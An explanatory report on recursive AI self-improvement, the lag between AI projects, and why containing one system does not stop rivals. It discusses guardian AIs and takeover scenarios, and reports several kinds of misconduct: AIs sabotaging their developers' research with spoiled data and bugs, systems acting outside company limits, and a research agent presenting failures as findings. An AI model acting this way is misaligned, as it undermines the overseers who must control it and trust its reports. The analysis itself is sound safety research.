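# Limits on self-improving AI and on the number of projects building it

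## Self-improving AI and the projects that could build it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Some researchers expect this to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. One worry is that the makers of such a system might lose control of it. Another is that even if one company keeps its system within limits, another company or a state can build one with similar methods and looser limits, or none.

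### How developers make a model

An AI model of the kind at issue is a large mathematical function that takes in text, images or computer code and produces more of the same. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program has the model predict each next word or piece of a word in a vast amount of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a great many adjustments, the model can write, translate and program. The developer then gives it tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code that must pass a test, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The finished model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run as many copies as the chips allow.

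Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies seldom publish their totals, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, from August 2025.

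More compute raises capability by allowing a larger model and more training text, while research ideas raise it by getting more out of each calculation. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fifth of GPT-4's total. It scored 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while the original GPT-4 scored 126. Better training methods do not explain all of that difference, because newer models also do more calculation while they answer a question, and later developers can train on the output of earlier models.

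In a smaller case that shows the effect of ideas more directly, an AI system found some of the ideas itself. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an article from *The Economist*, describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy built Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. Training GPT-2 had taken 168 hours on 32 chips. Karpathy needed three hours on eight modern chips, and cut that to just over two hours with some months of further work. In March 2026 he handed the job to an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a long task step by step. Within a week the agent had cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes. Its changes were ordinary, such as better starting values for the training run, but Karpathy had missed them. Nanochat is tiny, so a failed experiment on it takes up one computer for an hour or two, whereas a failed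 experiment at full scale can tie up a data centre.

For that reason, ideas and computing power depend on each other. Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, but companies also need those chips to serve paying customers and train the next big model. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in the same article that the more customers use AI, the less capacity is left for research in the short term. Ideas can also free up chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, proposed a way of spreading work across Google's data centres that saved 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also proposed a better method for multiplying matrices that sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main model, by 1%.

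### Good's argument and the modern definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) made the classic argument that machines might take over the work of designing machines. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

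Quotations of Good sometimes leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. He was still hopeful, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine.

Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably." If a machine surpasses every human designer, it can design a better machine than a human could. But the premises don't establish how much better that machine would be, how long the work would take, or whether each further improvement would be harder to find than the last. These factors determine whether progress explodes or gradually fades. Good's condition that the machine be docile also applies only to *the first* machine, not to a second one that somebody else builds.

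Modern definitions of self-improving AI are less demanding than Good's, because a system needs to be good at AI research to improve AI, not better than every human at everything. The definitions still vary, and people who disagree about whether the process has begun are often using different ones. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use it for AI systems that begin contributing to their own improvement. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, found the same split among the leading companies. It also quoted the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun's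 view that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, since developers already use each generation of models to write code for the next.

Under the strict definition, AI self-improvement had not begun by late 2026, at least not in public. Several laboratories reported that AI wrote most of their new code, but Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successor. They also found no systematic reporting that would show outsiders how much AI speeds up the work. The closest examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Anthropic redacted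 more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

### The projects

In this report, a project is a company, state or consortium with the staff, computing power and intent to build the most capable AI. In late 2026 the leading projects are companies in the United States and China. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The main Chinese ones are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The table gives a leading model from seven of these nine, with scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

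| Project | Country | Model | Score on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | 156–167 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | 154–165 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | 153–164 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155 | 151–164 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 152 | 148–159 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150 | 147–159 |
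| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 150 | 148–157 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order within each country means little. The model names are also out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In early December, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

Some developers, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading American developers keep their strongest models closed, though OpenAI and Google have published the weights of weaker ones. Reflection AI, a New York company, is building open-weight models intended to compete with the best. Open weights increase the number of groups that could build self-improving AI, because a group that could never afford to train such a model can start from a finished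 one. The original developer cannot take the weights back once others have downloaded them.

The projects also have different goals. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, Mint reported in September 2026, though the company admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Musk said in March that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has rejected the goal of an unbounded system with high autonomy and wants advanced AI "within limits", but any restraint by Microsoft does nothing to slow xAI.

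### How far apart they are

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and the gap between them and Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. These figures come from WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei has an interest in making the delay look like a large sacrifice, but outside estimates of the gap with China fall in the same range.

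Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from that figure. Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three more unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October. The ChinaTalk article adds two months to the lead to account for such delays. This is a personal estimate, though people outside the companies can't make a much more accurate one.

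The gap is not wider partly because the Chinese companies learn from the American ones. They can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and they can wait for others to prove a method before they commit chips to it. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about six and a half. The evidence for the second number is thin, as ChinaTalk concedes. If it is roughly right, distillation from the American companies' own products removes about half of the lead they would otherwise have.

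Open-weight models appear to be even closer to the frontier. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That lag equaled 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. These lags are surprisingly short compared with the seven-month lag for Chinese models, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. The averages may cover different periods, since the four-month figure covers only the first months of 2026.

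Other evidence suggests that four months is too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on public tests with scores on tests whose questions are private, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports longer lags for particular skills, with six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Taken together, the evidence suggests that freely downloadable models gain a capability between four and eight months after it appears in the best closed model.

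### One project and the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. He concludes that the risk depends heavily on how each of them builds it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

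The dispute depends on the difference between containment and prevention. Containment measures keep one AI system, its outputs and its weights within limits set by its makers, while prevention measures stop other projects from building an uncontained superintelligence. Anthropic can postpone its own training run and guard its own weights without anyone's permission, but it cannot postpone a run at OpenAI or Moonshot. Even if one project builds a self-improving system and keeps it under control, the next project, a few months behind, might not.

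## When AI research begins to sustain itself

The next project matters more if the methods behind a controlled AI system lead quickly to something much stronger. How quickly depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, compared the process to a nuclear pile, the kind of reactor that physicists first ran in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split leads on average to fewer than one further split, and grows without outside help if it leads to more than one. Builders can reach that point just by adding more uranium, without any change to the individual atoms.

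AI research passes the self-sustaining threshold when each round of AI-driven improvement comes faster than the last without added human effort or hardware. People often confuse this with full automation, where AI can do all the work of human AI researchers at the same cost. A company or government can also set its own threshold, such as a certain share of research done by AI, and tie safety measures to it. Several laboratories have written such thresholds into their policies.

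Reaching one of these lines does not mean reaching another. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), even full automation brings no explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Research can also speed itself up while people still do part of the work.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. If a new method halves the compute needed, A doubles. Let I be all the research effort that anyone has spent so far, and assume that software improves as a power of that total:

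A = I^r

The exponent r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles A, and if r is lower, it less than doubles A.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so assume that the effort supplied each month rises in proportion to A. To double A, the AI researchers have to multiply I by 2^(1/r). Since that factor is the same every time, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before. But A is also twice as high at every stage of the new doubling as it was at the same stage of the old one, so the effort arrives twice as fast. Dividing the effort by the speed gives the change in time:

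time for the next doubling ÷ time for this doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| Return to research (r) | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 | 4.4 years |
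| 1 | the same time | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that even an endless series would take less than five years in total. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, where capability goes to infinity in a finite time. No real system can do that, so the formula has to fail before then, probably because software can only get so efficient. With r at 0.7, progress slows down every year even though AI does all of the research.

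With a fixed staff of human researchers, however, effort arrives at a constant rate, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, or 1.59 times as long even when r is 1.5. This fits the record in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI research could escape this pattern only because AI systems can do research themselves.

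### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past data. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, and compare it with the growth in companies' inputs. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Taking both software and effort as tripling each year, they get an r of about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

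The value of r depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used. Other studies that count every stage of development put progress at 3.5 or 10 times a year, while one study of pretraining alone found 2.5 times a year for the largest models. If effort still triples each year, these figures would give an r of about 1.1, 2.1 and 0.8, respectively. Effort may also be growing faster than the historical figures suggest, which would make r lower than these estimates. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

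Forethought, a research organisation, has published the other main work on the question. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate much the same loop as above, assuming that compute for experiments stays constant and that AI research labour is proportional to the level of software. Their results depend on r, on how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, and on how far today's software is from the limit of possible efficiency. An earlier Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after automation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence.

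All of these figures come from a period when people did nearly all the research. They also depend on the assumption that an hour of AI work adds to the stock of ideas in the same way as an hour of human work, which nobody has tested at scale. The evidence narrows r only to between roughly 0.8 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes.

### Whether experiments need more chips

The derivation also assumed that better software raises research effort proportionally. Critics doubt this, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its products. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people used before, they might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

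To see how much this matters, suppose the formula is changed so that research effort rises only as A^s, where s is 1 if only thinking counts and 0 if only chips count. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r × s is above 1. With r at 1.5, progress would explode if s were 1, but if s is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.12 times as long as the one before and progress slows down.

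Nobody knows the value of s or whether it is constant. If researchers can make up for a lack of chips by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, s could stay fairly high. Otherwise, s falls towards zero as AI researchers become plentiful, and the loop stops sustaining itself however large r is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out which is closer to the truth in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* They used changes in the cost of researchers relative to chips, because a company that can replace one with the other will buy more of whichever has become cheaper. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which described those findings as inconclusive in their joint paper.

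Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) raised a related problem in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*. They found that pretraining methods had improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. Much of the progress therefore came from methods that help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once they are too far ahead of the compute available for training. In that case, an AI that invented ten years' worth of such methods in a month would have to wait for new data centres to benefit from them.

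The best counterexample is work like Karpathy's Nanochat, where an AI agent found several improvements on a single computer in a week. But results from such a small chatbot are weak evidence of which ideas will work in a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The companies could settle much of the dispute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but accept that it would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

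AI progress could still accelerate in some ways despite a shortage of chips. More capable models bring in more revenue, which companies spend on more chips to build even more capable models. This loop depends on construction, power supplies and investors, so it is slower than one that runs only through software. Local opposition can slow it further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

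### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to measure the loop. They measure model improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart. From the past relationship between compute and scores, they calculate that raising a model's score by one point with the same training compute requires roughly 15% better software. With r at about 1, that requires about 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if a one-point improvement in the model increases AI research effort by at least 15%.

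They then estimated how much each point had raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. Averaging 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research was not yet sustaining itself, though the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

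The 9% figure is probably too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, which people doing this kind of work have misjudged before. Engineering is also only part of research, so making engineers four times as fast does not make the laboratory's research four times as fast. In METR's survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

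The 15% figure is uncertain, however, because it depends on r. If software really improves tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to around 7% a point, which is below the figure from Anthropic's engineers. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The safest reading is that the loop was probably below the threshold in mid-2026, though nobody can say confidently by how much.

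Most tests of AI research ability give a system a number to improve, such as the time a training run takes, but much real research consists of deciding what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that works on tables of data can detect that new data differ from its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and rented chips to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

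They rejected both. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1. The agent had done all the engineering without help, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not fix, but it failed at judgement instead. In the persona project it planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. It tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and presented the failures as findings. The agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agent responded by adding caveats. Both projects ended with more than half of the credit unspent.

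When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures, although that model used up its money in about two days. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. The models tested are no longer the best available. The team could not properly test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

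Other evidence on judgement is more favourable to AI. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Making a good decision at a single step is easier than noticing, days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong. But single-step decisions still draw on the kind of skill that Kirgis and colleagues found missing, and by Anthropic's figures AI was getting better at them.

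In the model, poor judgement limits research in the same way as a shortage of chips. If people have to supply the judgement and their number stays the same, research effort cannot rise in full proportion to A. Some improvements need little judgement, such as faster code for a known calculation, and AI could make rapid progress on these for a short time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already reaches 50% of the hardware's maximum performance, and so can at most double in speed. The failed papers don't show how much progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended research, and how much from steady work on known measures, which AI already does well.

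### Whether an AI would have reason to refuse

All of this assumes that an AI able to do the research would do it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that it might not. He starts from the usual argument for fearing superintelligence, which is that a very capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to make sure its goals match its makers'. If this gives people a reason not to build a stronger AI, he argues, it gives an AI the same reason. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system that plans towards a goal would act.

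Salib gives two reasons to doubt that an AI could protect its goal by giving it to a successor. First, if an AI is trained to maximise the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal would be a stronger rival for the same metal. Second, and more importantly, a trained system's real goals may not be the ones its developers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with more keys than it could use, it kept collecting them all. A successor trained on the same rewards could pick up different habits. To prevent that, the first AI would have to identify its own goals among billions of weights and transfer them, which is close to a problem that human researchers have not solved.

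Salib expects that an AI will understand the danger of a stronger successor before it can build one, and will be able to build one before it can make one safe. He thinks an AI that could build a successor but not make it safe would hold back, so he predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that the first few such systems might cooperate better than human rivals do, for instance by showing each other their code.

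The argument has a large gap, which Salib partly acknowledges. He excludes AI that people use as a tool for improving AI, because a system that doesn't grasp its own goals has no reason to hold back. He also accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves. Those exceptions cover most of what the companies were doing in 2026, when people decided which models to train and AI did a growing share of the work. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers weeks. An AI with no settled goals, or with the goal of doing what its developers ask, would keep doing research for as long as they asked.

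Some kinds of self-improvement would also pass Salib's test. If an AI makes its code run faster, or runs more copies of itself on the same chips, its weights don't change and its goals stay more or less the same. Salib thinks that very fast systems or large groups of copies might still drift away from the original's aims, but he rates faster hardware as a fairly low risk to the AI. The loop in the derivation could begin with this sort of improvement.

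Salib suggests that AIs might stop people from building stronger models by spoiling their data, adding bugs to their code and producing useless results. Even if he is right about how such a system would act, this would not be very reassuring, because a laboratory whose AI did that would already have lost control of it. His argument is most useful as a reason not to assume that every capable system will try to improve itself. It gives developers no grounds for expecting the loop to stop.

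### Whether anyone could see the threshold coming

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number for AI research like the one physicists use for a nuclear reactor. He takes the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, counting only the part that survives testing and reaches the next model, and divides it by how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Improvements build on one another if the result is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The paper is theoretical, and he chose its parameters to illustrate different outcomes, so it can't be used to determine the number's current value. He does explain why the threshold would be hard to see.

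The main difficulty is that the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether a company's number is above 1. A company that doubles its staff and its chips will move faster even if its number stays below 1. If the number is just above 1, growth is slow at first. Suppose the number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next model. By Burtsev's equations, the extra progress would take almost two years to double with unlimited research capacity, and longer with less. During that time, charts of progress would look much like those from any other good period for AI.

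Companies can also cross the threshold together when none of them does so alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements in its own research and 0.4 in the other's, through published papers, staff who change jobs or shared tools. A company that measured only the effect on its own research, or an evaluator who looked only at that company, would find 0.7 and conclude that it was safe. Across both companies, however, each improvement would lead to 1.1 more, which is above the threshold of 1.

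Measuring the loop directly would be better than watching the charts, but most of the data are missing. Cunningham and colleagues found almost nothing public on how much the companies spend on running AI for research. They list this among the figures they would most like to see, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. Anthropic has since begun to publish an index of how much of its research Claude leads, which covers part of the second figure. But such an index measures automation, and a high share could go with either a rising or a falling rate of progress. Epoch AI's scale is also crude for the test, which depends on what happened to research when a model improved by one point. The range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.7 alone was 11 points wide.

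A company with full access to its own records could still get some warning. It could track how much research its staff and AI systems complete with a given number of chips, and whether each new model adds more to that output than the last one did. It would need several generations of models to tell a trend from noise, and it could cross the threshold in the meantime. Outsiders have less information, as METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic shows. So a few people inside the companies may see the threshold approaching, but they probably won't see when it is crossed, and a developer that waits for proof is likely to get it too late. The cautious course is to act at the low end of the estimates, where a model that is one point better raises research effort by about 7%. If Anthropic's engineers were right about their own productivity, the company had already passed that mark by the spring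 of 2026.

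## Why containing one system does not prevent the next

A developer that acts early and keeps its own AI under control does not thereby control the AI that others build. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) call a measure that affects one system a local solution, and one that ensures no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous a global solution. Most proposals researchers had made by then were local. A local solution can become global only if something such as an international agreement spreads it to everyone else, or if the first AI built on it becomes the only power in the world.

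Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions by how many advanced AIs the world ends up with:

- No AI: governments ban the technology, or something else prevents its use.
- One AI: the first superintelligence prevents the creation of any others.
- Many AIs: a large number of AIs keep one another in check and act as a police force against any that breaks loose.
- Humans inside AI: people become part of the AI, for example through brain implants or software copies of human brains.

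Putting humans inside AI depends on technology that is still far off, and it may not remove the problem. Turchin and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a more powerful AI that doesn't need people could arise inside such a system. Preventing that would still require a ban, a single dominant AI or an AI police force.

### The argument and its premises

The case that containment is not enough has three premises:

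1. Containment governs one system.
2. Other projects do not have to adopt it.
3. One uncontained superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all three are true, containment alone protects the world only while the lead lasts. *The second system problem*, by the blogger dynomight, illustrates this with a story in which a careful person solves the very hard problem of building a harmless AI. A careless neighbour sees how good it is, builds another without solving the problem, and everyone dies. The safe system makes matters slightly worse in the story, because its success gives the neighbour the idea.

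The first premise is true by definition. The second was true in late 2026, when Anthropic's six-week delay bound only Anthropic. Even containing a single system was an unsolved problem, since both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that year that their systems had acted outside the limits the companies had set. People can reasonably dispute only the third premise.

The philosopher Daniel Dewey gave the argument a simple mathematical form. He was writing about fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. If every project carries some risk of a catastrophe from fast takeoff, as Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, points out, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk. With a risk p for each of n projects, and if one project's failure makes another's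 no more likely:

chance of survival = (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5%. After ten projects, the chance of survival is 60%. If one of the ten contains its system perfectly, that chance rises only to 63%. If all ten cut their risk in half, it rises to 78%. But more projects would follow, and after thirty at the lower risk, the chance would fall to 47%.

Real projects are not independent, because they copy one another. A flaw or an improvement in a popular method could affect all of them at once. The formula also treats the tenth project as being as dangerous as the first, which may be wrong if the earlier ones have left the world better defended. But it does show why Dewey looks for a way to end the period of risk, since lowering the risk per project only slows the decline.

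Containing one system gains little time, because the leading companies are only months apart and freely downloadable models are not far behind them. Turchin and colleagues describe a leader whose competitors are years behind, giving it a "safety time gap" in which it could work on safety before anyone caught up. No project had such a lead in 2026.

If AI research has become self-sustaining, a lead that stays the same length in months can become a larger gap in software efficiency. In the earlier example with a return to research of 1.5, the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months and the fourth took six. A rival six months behind would trail by about half a doubling at the start and a full doubling by the fourth. With a return of 0.7, the same six months would shrink to about a fifth of a doubling. However, a wide gap does not stop the rival from eventually reaching the level at which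 an uncontained system is dangerous. It helps only if the leader can use its stronger system to stop the rival's.

### The containment dilemma

To stop another project, a system has to affect things outside its maker's laboratory, for example by disabling the rival's computers, directing robots or controlling the supply of chips. A system free to do these things is no longer contained, so a contained system can't stop other projects, even if it is perfectly safe. Yudkowsky has illustrated this with the example of a sponge, which does nothing dangerous but can't stop another project.

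dynomight goes through the usual ways to make an AI safe and finds that each one ruins it as a guardian. If its abilities are limited, an AI without the limits will outsmart it. If it can only follow orders, it will lose to one that pursues goals on its own. If it can only answer questions, it could not even win a video game against an AI that can act. If it has little access to the outside world, it cannot keep a hostile AI away from nuclear launch codes.

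The makers could instead give the guardian control of weapons systems and worldwide monitoring, and supervise it closely to keep it safe. But if supervision makes the guardian slower or less capable, someone else could overtake it by building an AI without supervision. dynomight sees three possibilities in that case. The makers can order the guardian to stop anyone else from building an AI, hope that its head start is too large to overcome, or hope that making an AI safe doesn't reduce its ability.

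The most promising use of a contained system is to have it advise people, who then carry out its plans. This partly avoids the dilemma. The AI could help a government find hidden projects, for example, or draft an agreement that its rivals would accept. But if its plans are too complicated for people to check, then people are acting for the AI, and containment does little to limit its influence. If people do check everything, they can stop a rival project that is still under construction, but they will probably be too slow against a finished superintelligence. Advice can therefore help prevent a second system mainly before that system exists, and its success depends on what governments are willing to do with it.

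### A guardian that does not improve itself

Another approach is to build an AI strong enough to stop other projects but unable to improve itself. Turchin and colleagues cite an argument by Kaj Sotala, who studies the risks of advanced AI, that a system could gain a decisive advantage without self-improvement if it were good enough at designing weapons or at military and political planning. Its makers could then gain power over the world without relying on recursive self-improvement, which is unpredictable. One version, which Turchin and colleagues call an "AI king", is a software copy of a human brain running on very fast hardware. They admit that this would be controversial on technical, political and moral grounds.

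Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, made the best-known proposal of this type in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

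Goertzel argues that nobody can halt the advance of technology, and that as it continues, smaller and less skilled groups can do more damage and people become less able to watch for it. He adds that an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably does good, and that a permanent limit on technology would be undesirable. This leaves a temporary nanny, a conclusion he disliked. He compared the nanny to government, which he found offensive but necessary. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence permanently.

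In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the claim that a nanny AI would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Nanny AI*, they argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Goertzel had heard a stronger version, that a nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that kept its good goals, and called it "wholly implausible". He replied that keeping the same goals through repeated radical redesigns is a deep theoretical problem, and that a system that does not redesign itself avoids it.

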